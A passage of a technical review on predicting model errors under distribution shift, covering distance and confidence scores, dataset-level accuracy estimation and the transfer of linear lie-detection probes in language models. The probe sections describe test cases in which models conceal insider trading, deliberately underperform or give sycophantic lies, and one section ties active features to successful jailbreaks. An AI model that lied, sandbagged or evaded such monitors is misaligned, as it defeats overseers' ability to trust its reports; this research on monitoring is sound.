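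Meyer and Pebesma use importance weights to measure distance, but a neural network's representation might serve the same purpose by itself. They mention a 2019 proposal by Janet and colleagues to measure distance in the network's internal space for this reason, but such a distance isn't available for random forests. An internal distance may track error better or worse than a weighted one, depending on what information the network has kept. Novelty doesn't always predict error in science either, as Yu and colleagues showed with their results on materials.

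### Summaries, translations and answers

For a language model that writes text, the nearest equivalent to a single output probability is perplexity, which is low when the model gave a high probability to each word (or part of a word) it wrote. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared perplexity with relative Mahalanobis distance on two models, one summarising BBC news articles and the other translating English into French. To calculate this distance, they averaged the model's representations over the text and measured how much further that average lay from the training texts than from general web text.

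People rated 400 summaries from 1 to 5. A quarter summarized BBC articles, a quarter summarized news from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the rest summarized Reddit stories and chat dialogues. The table shows how well each score's ranking of the summaries agreed with the human ranking, as a Kendall correlation, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical order.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
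|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, by adding percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

On familiar articles, distance barely predicted summary quality. Once the test mixed in other sources, distance predicted quality better than perplexity did, and perplexity's correlation with quality fell to 0.068 on the chat dialogues. One common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". Combining distance with perplexity worked best on the mixture, with almost no loss on the BBC articles.

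Part of the gain may come from telling the sources apart. The model summarised dialogues worse than news, so a score that only detected dialogues would correlate with quality in the mixed test. Such a score would be useful to a system that receives both, but it wouldn't show which of two dialogues had the better summary. In translation, where the sources differed less, distance predicted quality less well than perplexity even on the mixture (0.195 against 0.286), and the combination reached 0.361.

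Legal texts were an exception. Their distances did not mark them as new (AUROC below 0.4), which counts as a failure of novelty detection. But the model translated them well, so accepting them was right. Their vocabulary overlapped heavily with the training data.

In later work on general-purpose models, distance at first predicted wrong answers poorly. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They scored each method on a scale where deferring at random gets 0 and deferring on the worst answers first gets 1. When they used one averaged representation per answer, as Ren and colleagues did, Mahalanobis distance usually scored close to 0 or below.

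They then made three changes. They computed a distance for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer and then averaged the distances, so that an odd token would still affect the result. They fitted the mean and covariance only to tokens from good answers, which raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the data sets. Finally, they trained a linear regression on labelled answers to combine the distances from all the layers. The table gives results for Llama with relative distances.

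| Questions | Sequence probability | Token distances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| CoQA, reading comprehension | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| GSM8k, school mathematics | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

The distances predicted wrong answers clearly better than the model's probability did on mathematics and somewhat better on exams, but much worse on general knowledge. Adding the probability to the distances improved the predictions in every row. But the regression is trained on right and wrong answers, so the method is partly a probe for correctness, and the results can't be credited to distance alone.

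When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the regression on every data set except the one they tested, the combined score fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA, well below the 0.277 of plain probability. On MMLU it fell only to 0.681. A different way of merging the two scores held up better, with 0.283 on TruthfulQA and 0.770 on MMLU. So a detector meant to warn about unfamiliar inputs can itself become unreliable on them, and how unreliable depends partly on how it combines its signals.

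### Counting active features

We can also measure how unusual a representation is without comparing it to stored data. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's representations from a large dictionary of features, using as few of them as possible. They expected the representations of unusual inputs to need more features, to be rebuilt less accurately, or both.

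Their score adds the two signs together:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here *x* is the representation, *z*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of feature *i*, and *Dz* is the reconstruction of *x*. The first term is the reconstruction error divided by its typical size *s*. In the second term, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of training examples in which feature *i* is active. A feature active in half the examples adds nothing, while one active in 1% adds about 4.6 per unit of strength, so rare features dominate the sum.

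The researchers trained a small language model on children's stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos to its input. With a typo in every word, the model's representations used nearly 30% more features. The researchers repeated the count on Llama 3.1 8B with MMLU questions. Typos in just 5% of the words reduced Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and with more typos, the feature count rose and accuracy fell further. At the same 5%, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, whose features outsiders can't inspect.

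Both trends are averages over many questions. More typos lead to more active features and more errors, but this doesn't show that, of two questions with the same number of typos, Llama gets the one with more active features wrong. In the small model, the scores of individual texts with typos in a fifth of their words also overlapped considerably with those of ordinary texts.

The evidence on single inputs is stronger for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Llama's last prompt token had more active features when a jailbreak succeeded than when it failed. Of the hundred features most associated with success, an average of 10.2 were active in successful jailbreaks and 5.3 in failed ones, though choosing the features this way creates some of the gap. On typos, the score's correlations with Mahalanobis distance and entropy (the spread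 of the output probabilities) were both below 0.09 in absolute value. It therefore measures something different from either, but Suresh and colleagues demonstrated its value mainly for choosing training examples, not for deciding when to defer.

### Missing data and ambiguous cases

A common explanation for these results is that confidence and distance catch errors with different causes. Consider a network that reads handwritten digits. A sloppy figure halfway between a 3 and an 8 lies near many training examples, so its distance is small, but low confidence would catch the error because the network splits its probability between the two digits. A Greek letter may be labeled 8 with near certainty, but distance would catch that error because the letter lies far from all the training examples. Ren and colleagues explain their own results this way, following the work on DDU. Uncertainty from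 ambiguity in the data is usually called aleatoric, and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic.

Several results are consistent with this. On familiar inputs, where training data are plentiful, confidence outperformed distance in the image benchmarks, and perplexity outperformed it on BBC articles. Distance worked well on the simulated maps, which had few samples and no ambiguity. It also had a small advantage on some new classes, which had no examples in the training data.

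Corrupted images fit less well. Confidence ranked the errors on them better than distance did on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although distance should have an advantage on heavy blur when the network was trained without it. One reason may be that the network still classifies many blurred images correctly. Blur moves all of them away from the training data, but the network's confidence tends to fall most on those it can't recognise.

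Another reason, according to Shin and Kim, is that distance and confidence often measure the same thing. Training pushes the representation to separate the classes, so a large part of any distance reflects how clearly an image belongs to its class. The final layer has already turned that information into a probability. To test this, they compared the distance to examples of the predicted class with the distance to all examples. Used alone, the class-specific distance had an AUROC for detecting errors 5.6 percentage points higher than the distance to all examples. When each was combined with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points.

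The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Jaeger and colleagues ran each network 50 times with random parts switched off, then calculated two measures, one meant to capture ambiguity and the other missing knowledge. The ambiguity measure did better on familiar images, as expected, but the missing-knowledge measure did not do better on shifted ones. The division is a reasonable guide to which score to try first, but it is less reliable for predicting which will do better on a particular kind of shift.

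### Combining the two

If a distance mostly duplicates the model's confidence, it is useful only for the information it adds. Shin and Kim built their score, CANARY, on this principle. In ViT-B/16, whose representation has 768 numbers, they discard the 512 directions in which the training data vary most and keep the other 256. In those 256 directions, they measure the distance from the input to the 100th-nearest training image that has the predicted label and that the network classified correctly. Like Plaut's agent, CANARY uses only stored cases that support the proposed answer.

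It then converts both signals to percentiles. *s*<sub>m</sub> is the share of correctly classified validation images with lower confidence than the new image, and *s*<sub>r</sub> is the share with a larger distance. The combined score is

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

and lower values mean more doubt. Suppose one image has ordinary confidence (0.5) but an extreme distance (0.01), while another has rather low confidence (0.1) and an ordinary distance (0.5). With *w* = 0.7, they score −1.87 and −1.82, so the system doubts them about equally. With *w* = 0.95, they score −0.89 and −2.22, and the system would defer on the second long before the first.

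Shin and Kim chose *w* for each network using only ordinary validation images. It was 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence was least informative, and as high as 0.95 for networks whose confidence was more informative. On their main measure, CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, and fell short by a negligible amount in the other three. No other score was nearly as consistent. The trust score, for instance, lost up to 0.13 AUROC on some tests.

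However, the gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4 and by less than 0.001 on ViT-B/16. The gains were largest for networks with poor confidence and for natural photographs. Distance added more in the language-model tests, where the inputs came from very different sources or where the researchers had labelled answers to fit the combination.

Both signals miss some errors. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect a shifted image whose representation is typical of the wrong class. The network is then confident, and the nearest stored examples all support its answer.

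## Whether representations predict accuracy on a whole new dataset

The task is to estimate a trained model's accuracy on data from a new source, using only the unlabelled inputs. For example, a hospital that wants to use another hospital's X-ray classifier may have thousands of its own scans but no confirmed diagnoses to test it on. It needs to know roughly how many of the classifier's answers will be wrong, not which ones. This should be easier than predicting errors on single inputs, because overestimating the chance of error on some scans can cancel underestimating it on others.

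### Distance between two sets of features

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance measure how far one point is from a set of points. Comparing a whole new dataset with the training data requires a distance between two sets. The Fréchet distance compares their means and covariance matrices:

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

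Here μ<sub>1</sub> and Σ<sub>1</sub> are the mean and covariance of the training data's representations, μ<sub>2</sub> and Σ<sub>2</sub> are those of the new data's, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the training data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new data have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

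In its general form, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) finds the function in a given family whose average differs most between the two sets. The simplest version is the distance between the two mean vectors, ‖μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>‖. In the example this distance is 3, and it would still be 3 if the two sets had the same spread.

### A strong correlation on altered images

In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) tested whether accuracy falls as the Fréchet distance grows. To get many datasets with known labels, they took one labelled set of photographs, cut out the objects, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and applied three random changes such as rotation or a shift in colour. Each combination gave a new dataset with the original labels. They made 1,600 such datasets from photographs and 3,000 from handwritten digits. The rank correlation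 between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 in both cases.

They then fitted a straight line to these datasets and used it to predict accuracy on real ones. The line predicted 26% for a collection of house numbers, where the true accuracy was 25%, and 50% for another set of handwritten digits, where it was 64%. For photographs from a collection called Caltech, it predicted 80%, but the true accuracy was 93%. Caltech photographs show one prominent object on a plain background, which makes them easy to classify but very different from the cluttered training photographs. A small neural network that received the mean and covariance as well as the distance predicted 89% for Caltech. Deng and Zheng suggest that it had learned that plain backgrounds don't reduce accuracy.

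### The same distances on natural shifts

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) made the test harder in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* by using different kinds of shift for fitting and testing. For each of twelve networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a line predicting loss of accuracy from distance, using images with artificial corruptions such as noise, fog and compression. They then applied the line to other corruptions, mainly blur, and to six natural shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames and sketches. A final test used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong.

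The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points. The "old-or-new classifier" is a linear classifier trained to distinguish the new images' features from those of the old images. Its AUROC serves as the distance.

| Method | Other corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss of accuracy | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Old-or-new classifier | 4 | 21 | 94 |
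| Fréchet distance | 4 | 11 | 71 |
| MMD | 5 | 10 | 74 |
| Average confidence | 8 | 9 | 48 |
| Difference of confidences | 4 | 5 | 39 |

On other corruptions, the distances predicted accuracy about as well as any other method. On natural shifts, they did worse than using the network's average confidence as the estimate, which requires no fitting. The old-or-new classifier, which measures novelty most directly, was barely better than assuming no loss of accuracy.

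The best method, difference of confidences, also comes from the network's output:

$$\text{DoC} = \text{AC}_{\text{old}} - \text{AC}_{\text{new}}$$

AC uses a network's average confidence on a dataset as an estimate of its accuracy there. Suppose a network's average confidence is 85% on familiar images and 60% on sketches, but it gets only 76% of the familiar images right. AC would estimate its accuracy on sketches at 60%, even though the network was already overconfident by 9 points on familiar images. Subtracting the 25-point fall in confidence from the known accuracy of 76% corrects for that overconfidence and gives 51%. This correction alone reduced the average error on natural shifts from about 9 points to 7. Fitting a line from the fall in confidence to the fall in accuracy, as was done for the distances, reduced it to 5.

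Confidence probably did better because it depends on the final layer, which responds only to changes that affect the choice of class. A change of style can move the features a long way without affecting that choice, as with the Caltech photographs. But when Guillory and colleagues fitted the lines on natural shifts and tested them on corruptions, the Fréchet distance did better, with an error of about 5 points against 7 to 10 for difference of confidences. Distance therefore carries information about accuracy, but how much accuracy drops at a given distance seems to depend on the kind of shift. Someone with only unlabelled data can't check whether the new shift resembles the ones used for fitting.

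No method coped with ImageNet-A. Even difference of confidences was off by 39 points, since networks are often confident on these photographs and wrong.

### Changing what the distance measures

Two datasets can be almost equally far from the training data and still differ in difficulty. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, found two corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 with Fréchet distances from the training data of 223.4 and 224.0. The same network classified 61% of the images in one correctly and 47% in the other.

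Their alternative ignores the training data and measures how well the new images separate into classes. It groups the images by the label the network gives them, finds the mean of each group, and measures how widely these means are spread:

$$S = \log \frac{\sum_j m_j \lVert \bar\mu - \mu_j \rVert^2}{k-1}$$

Here *m*<sub>j</sub> is the number of images in group *j*, μ<sub>j</sub> is the group's mean, μ̄ is the mean of all the images, and *k* is the number of classes. If corruption makes the network's representations of cats and dogs more similar, their group means move together and the score falls. On corrupted images from a smaller version of ImageNet, the score explained 97% of the variation in error, compared with 85% for the Fréchet distance and 73% for average confidence. How tightly each group clustered around its own mean was almost unrelated to error. But all of these tests used artificial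 corruptions, and the Fréchet distance had also predicted accuracy well on those but failed on natural shifts.

*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) adds a distance check to thresholded confidence. Thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar images below it equals the known error rate, then uses the share of new images above it as the estimated accuracy. The distance check averages each new image's distance to its 25 nearest training images, and counts the image as wrong if that average exceeds the 99th percentile for familiar images. If 800 of 1,000 new images pass the confidence threshold but 150 of those are too far away, the estimate falls from 80% to 65%.

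The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points for five of their tasks. The distance check uses a separate threshold for each predicted class.

| Shift | Confidence only | With distance check |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 |
| Tissue slides from a different site | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Photographs to paintings, sketches and cartoons | 46.0 | 26.2 |
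| Wildlife cameras in new locations | 7.2 | 9.1 |

The check reduced the error in estimated accuracy by a median of 30% across all the tasks, and it worked better with nearest-neighbour distance than with Mahalanobis distance. It counts every distant image as an error, though the model often classifies such images correctly. It still improves most estimates because estimates based on confidence tend to be too high on shifted data, and the check can only lower them. When the shift is very large, as from photographs to cartoons, it can reject too many images and make the estimate too low. It failed on the wildlife cameras because the familiar images used to set the thresholds did not include every species.

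### Bounds from disagreement

An estimate with a small average error can still be far too optimistic for one hospital. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore look for an upper limit on the model's error. They train a second classifier, the critic, on the same representations or on the model's output scores. It is trained to agree with the model on the old data and disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. If training produces no simple rule that does this, they consider it unlikely that the true labels follow one.

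The limit on the new error is

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{old}} + (\text{disagreement}_{\text{new}} - \text{disagreement}_{\text{old}})$$

plus a margin that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If the model is wrong on 5% of the old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old data and 30% of the new, the limit is 33%. This holds only if the true labels produce no larger a gap than the critic does.

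Rosenfeld and Garg compared methods on eleven groups of image datasets. Coverage here is the share of shifts where the true error was no higher than the estimate.

| Method | Average error of estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 17% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Disagreement bound, from output scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| The same, without the margin | 8.3 points | 76% |

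The confidence methods usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy was lower. For a system whose mistakes are dangerous, the disagreement bound may be the better choice despite its larger average error.

The bound's coverage fell to 75% for networks trained to represent old and new data similarly, because that training removes the differences a critic relies on. *ODD* (2025), a later version of the method, reduces the average error but loses some coverage.

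### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Difference of confidences is no longer the strongest baseline. *ALSA* (2025), which predicts accuracy using anchor points in the space of a classifier's raw output scores, tested it on two newer collections of CIFAR-10 photographs. Its predictions were off by 4.7 and 7.8 points, compared with 1.3 and 4.6 for thresholded confidence. The better of ALSA's two variants was off by 1.2 and 0.6, but a different variant was better on each collection, and a user without labels could not have known which to choose. On corrupted images, thresholded confidence was more accurate than both ALSA variants.

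Rare classes make accuracy harder to estimate. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), estimates for heart images from only the two rarest classes were off by an average of 14.4 points using difference of confidences and 3.2 using thresholded confidence. Calibrating confidence separately for each class reduced the error for difference of confidences to 5.1 points. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that any method becomes unreliable under shift if all its evidence comes from the model under test, whose predictions may be biased. The paper's own method adds evidence from a separate foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data.

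*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) measures the average distance between pairs of representations in a set of questions, which is similar to the class-separation score. The experiment used sets in which the model had answered anywhere from 0% to 100% of the questions correctly. In every model and dataset tested, sets with more correct answers had more spread-out representations. Spread can therefore help to rank sets of questions by difficulty, but it doesn't give a calibrated estimate of accuracy. A dataset from a new source may also differ in spread for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The experiment avoided this problem by drawing all its questions from the same pool.

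### Predicting transfer from the training data alone

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) try to predict how well a network will adapt before seeing any new data. They study the cloud of points that each training class forms in the representation, which they call its manifold. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10 with different designs and settings, all with test accuracies between 88% and 95%. They froze each network's representations and trained a new linear classifier on them for unfamiliar classes. "Transfer" here means that the features are useful for a new task, which is a weaker requirement than the network's own answers staying correct.

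Their measures come from a formula for how easily a flat boundary can separate the classes:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\, D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}$$

*N*<sub>crit</sub> is the smallest number of random directions that keeps the classes separable at least half the time, so a lower value means easier separation. *P* is the number of classes, *D* is the effective number of directions in which each cloud spreads, and *R* is the size of the clouds relative to their distance from the centre. Ψ, the utility, ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a network compresses the clouds more than separation requires.

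According to the formula, a low *D* makes the training classes easier to separate, but networks with a low *D* and a low Ψ did worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues think these networks had specialised too narrowly, relying on a few features that suited the training classes. This fits the earlier evidence that narrow training discards differences a later task may need.

They then applied the two measures to ImageNet networks that the PyTorch software library offers in an older and a newer version. The newer version always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. In one pair, ImageNet accuracy rose from 78% to 81%, but *D* fell from 11.1 to 8.6, and accuracy at recognising aircraft models with a new linear classifier fell from 43% to 26%. Over 126 such comparisons, choosing by geometry identified the better version 73% of the time, compared with only 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

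These comparisons are not independent, since eight of the networks belong to one family, RegNet. For the two largest vision transformers, the geometry predicted correctly in only 5 of 18 comparisons. Geometry also did not predict accuracy on corrupted images of the original classes. Ordinary test accuracy predicted this best, though not reliably.

### When closeness predicts failure

In the studies so far, closeness to the training data usually predicted better performance. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a case where closeness predicts failure. They asked language models questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions where the model could answer each step separately, so a wrong answer meant it had failed to combine them.

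Lu and colleagues represent each step as a direction in the model's internal space. They take the model's representation of "author of *1984*" and of "birth year of George Orwell", and subtract the average representation of similar prompts, because otherwise the angles mostly reflect the type of prompt. They then compute the interference between the directions *a*<sub>i</sub>:

$$\text{CI} = \max_i \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \ne i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

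*S* is the set of directions involved. With two directions, the interference is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at a right angle and 0.25 at 60 degrees.

A small angle between two concepts' directions can cause errors. Suppose both concepts are active with strength 1, and a later layer measures the strength of the first by projecting the combined representation onto its direction. The result is 1, which is correct, if the directions are at a right angle, but 1.5 if they are at 60 degrees, because half of the second concept's strength is added to the first. A perfect decoder could correct for the overlap when few concepts are active, but even a little noise makes the correction unreliable if the directions are close.

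In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. That correlation is across groups of questions with similar interference. Averaging within groups removes most of the variation between single questions, so the figure overstates how well the measure identifies individual failures, although the measure still ranked them better than chance. Two other models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, gave similar results. Computing the measure doesn't require running the model on the combined question, but Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the data to choose which layer to measure.

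They also measured interference between a fact in English and the directions typical of another language, to predict whether the model could recall the fact in that language. Interference predicted recall better than the baseline for every language in Llama-3.2-3B and for every language except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen's training was heavily bilingual, so it may store some facts directly in Chinese without combining them with a language direction.

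This result is compatible with the case for familiarity because it concerns a different distance. Closeness to past inputs is a good sign because old answers may still apply. Lu and colleagues instead measure the distance between two concepts that the model must distinguish within one input. If that distance is short, the model may confuse them. Xie and colleagues' score follows the same logic, since overlapping classes lead to errors.

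### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

All these methods assume something about how the correct labels relate to the inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that without such an assumption, no one can put an upper limit on the error on new data. Suppose a model reads a test result *x* and answers "ill" if it is 3 or more. If it moves to a new source with the same inputs but the opposite labels, it gives the same answers as before, and every answer that was right is now wrong.

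| True label | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 4 | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old source | healthy | healthy | ill | ill | 100% |
| New source | ill | ill | healthy | healthy | 0% |

The inputs are identical, so their representations are too. The Fréchet distance and MMD are zero, every nearest neighbour is at distance zero, and the model's confidence is unchanged. The critic also fails, because its predictions cannot match the model's on the old inputs and differ on identical new ones. A better representation wouldn't help, since nothing in the inputs reflects the change.

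Rosenfeld and Garg consider a complete reversal unlikely in practice, but smaller changes are easy to imagine. If a medical authority lowers the cutoff for a diagnosis, the correct label for some patients changes from "healthy" to "ill" even though their test results haven't changed. Detecting such a change requires correct labels from the new source. A random sample of 100 labels is enough to estimate accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. An agent with a mentor can collect this sample by asking about randomly chosen inputs, including ones that look entirely familiar.

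## Whether probes transfer, and what predicts it

Distance can show that a representation is unusual, but not what is wrong with it. With labelled examples, one can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the representation, such as whether a statement is a lie or an answer is correct. But a probe trained on one kind of lie may fail on another, so we need to ask where probes transfer, as well as where the model's competence does.

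### A direction instead of a distance

To train a probe, researchers run labelled statements through a model and record the representation *z* of each one at a chosen layer. The model itself doesn't change. A linear probe multiplies every number in *z* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training, usually by logistic regression, adjusts *w* and *b* so that lies get high probabilities and honest statements get low ones. The weights define a direction in the representation space, and only an input's position along that direction affects its score.

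Suppose a representation has two numbers, and honest statements cluster around (−1, 0) and lies around (1, 0). The probe then uses only the first number. If the stored data include both clusters, a lie at (1, 0) is close to stored examples, so nearest-neighbour distance misses it, but the probe flags it. An input at (−1, 50) is far from all the training data, yet the probe scores it the same as a typical honest statement. A probe can therefore catch failures that distance misses because they resemble stored examples, but it doesn't show when an input is outside the range where the probe works.

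Early results on transfer were mixed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in 2023 to predict whether statements were true, and that Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed on simple negations. The probes may have learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data. *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 probes trained on Llama-2-13b-chat, an older open model, and tested on 18 datasets. Among probes on middle and late layers, 36% reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset. That is a modest standard, because if the best probe is 95% accurate, 80% of that is 76%, and guessing gives 50% on questions with two possible answers.

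### Facts, fictions and flattery

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues studied which kinds of truth and lying share a direction in a model's representations. They mainly used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For each reply, they averaged the representations at one middle layer over the reply's words to get a single vector of 8,192 numbers. They repeated key tests on smaller Llama and Qwen models.

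Five datasets covered different types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Three came from existing tests of honesty, in which a model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms or lies while playing a role. The researchers built two more themselves:

- **Sycophantic lying.** They asked the model science questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model gave up its original answer for the expert's.
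- **Expectation-inverted lying.** They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counted as the lie, because the user expected a false one.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four and on some existing honesty tests, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

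A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying did worse than guessing on the five truth types, with an AUROC of about 0.28 (reversing its scores would give 0.72). This is probably because it had partly learned to detect literal truth, which counts as lying in its training data and as honesty everywhere else. A monitor using this probe would tend to flag honest statements and pass false ones.

Ying and his co-authors then trained a single probe on all the domains together. It did about as well on each domain as the probe trained only on that domain. They conclude that a general direction exists, but that training on one domain doesn't find it, because many directions separate the examples of a single domain. They also deleted the general directions from the representations and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe still worked in its own domain but was close to chance in the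 others. The "spectrum" in the title is the range from directions that work in every domain to directions that work in only one.

The joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, so its success doesn't show that it would catch a new kind. The researchers warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new types of deception.

### When the model changes

Transfer also depends on the model's training. Ying and colleagues compared base models with the chat models made from them by further training. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Further training seems to have moved sycophantic lying away from other lying in the representation. In the Qwen models, this separation appeared only when the researchers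 constrained the probes' weights more strongly, so the effect is less certain.

A probe can also become outdated when developers update the model it monitors. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), storing a model's weights at lower precision left most probes intact, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. The information usually survived fine-tuning, but in a slightly different direction from the one the probe was reading. Which probes would fail was predictable, and they could sometimes be realigned without new labels. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harm probes on four base models and had more success reusing them unchanged on two successors of each.

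### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Most pairs of Ying and colleagues' probes were nearly at right angles, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. The usual measure of the angle is its cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle, and it was close to 0 for these pairs. A cosine near 0 therefore did not rule out transfer, even though the angle should help to predict transfer if a probe's success depends on its direction.

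They replaced it with Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here *w*<sub>A</sub> is the probe trained on the old domain, *w*<sub>B</sub> is a reference probe trained on the new one, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the new data. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data.

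Suppose the new data consist of two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1. One probe has weights (1, 2) and the other (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, so they seem to point in roughly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92. The first number varies so much more than the second that it largely determines both probes' scores, so they rank most inputs similarly.

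Mahalanobis cosine similarity is easily confused with Mahalanobis distance, but it compares probes rather than inputs and uses the covariance matrix rather than its inverse. It therefore gives little weight to directions in which the data hardly vary, since these have little effect on any probe's scores. Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences along those directions.

Across all pairs of datasets, a linear fit on Mahalanobis cosine similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Ordinary cosine similarity does worse because the data effectively vary in fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, and differences in the other dimensions hide agreement in the few where the data vary.

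### Why the relation is almost a straight line

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeats the test on more models and subjects, measuring AUROC on held-out examples. The table gives R² for each measure.

| Model and subject | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, truth | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama 70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
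| Llama 70B, general text classification | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama 8B, truth | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 7B, truth | 0.99 | 0.66 |

They also derived the relation mathematically, assuming that the two classes are the same size and that the scores in each follow a bell curve. The relation depends on the old probe's signal-to-noise ratio *s* on the new task, which is the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the spread of scores within a class.

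Scale the scores so that the spread within each class is 1, which puts the class averages *s* apart. Now pick one random lie and one random honest statement. The difference between their scores is *s* on average, with a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

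where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

For the similarity, suppose the reference probe separates the new classes so cleanly that its scores amount to the labels, +1 for lies and −1 for honest statements. The old probe's scores average *s*/2 for lies and −*s*/2 for honest statements, so their covariance with the labels is *s*/2. Their total variance is 1 within the classes plus *s*²/4 between them. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives the correlation:

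$$\frac{s/2}{\sqrt{1+s^2/4}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

| *s* | AUROC | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
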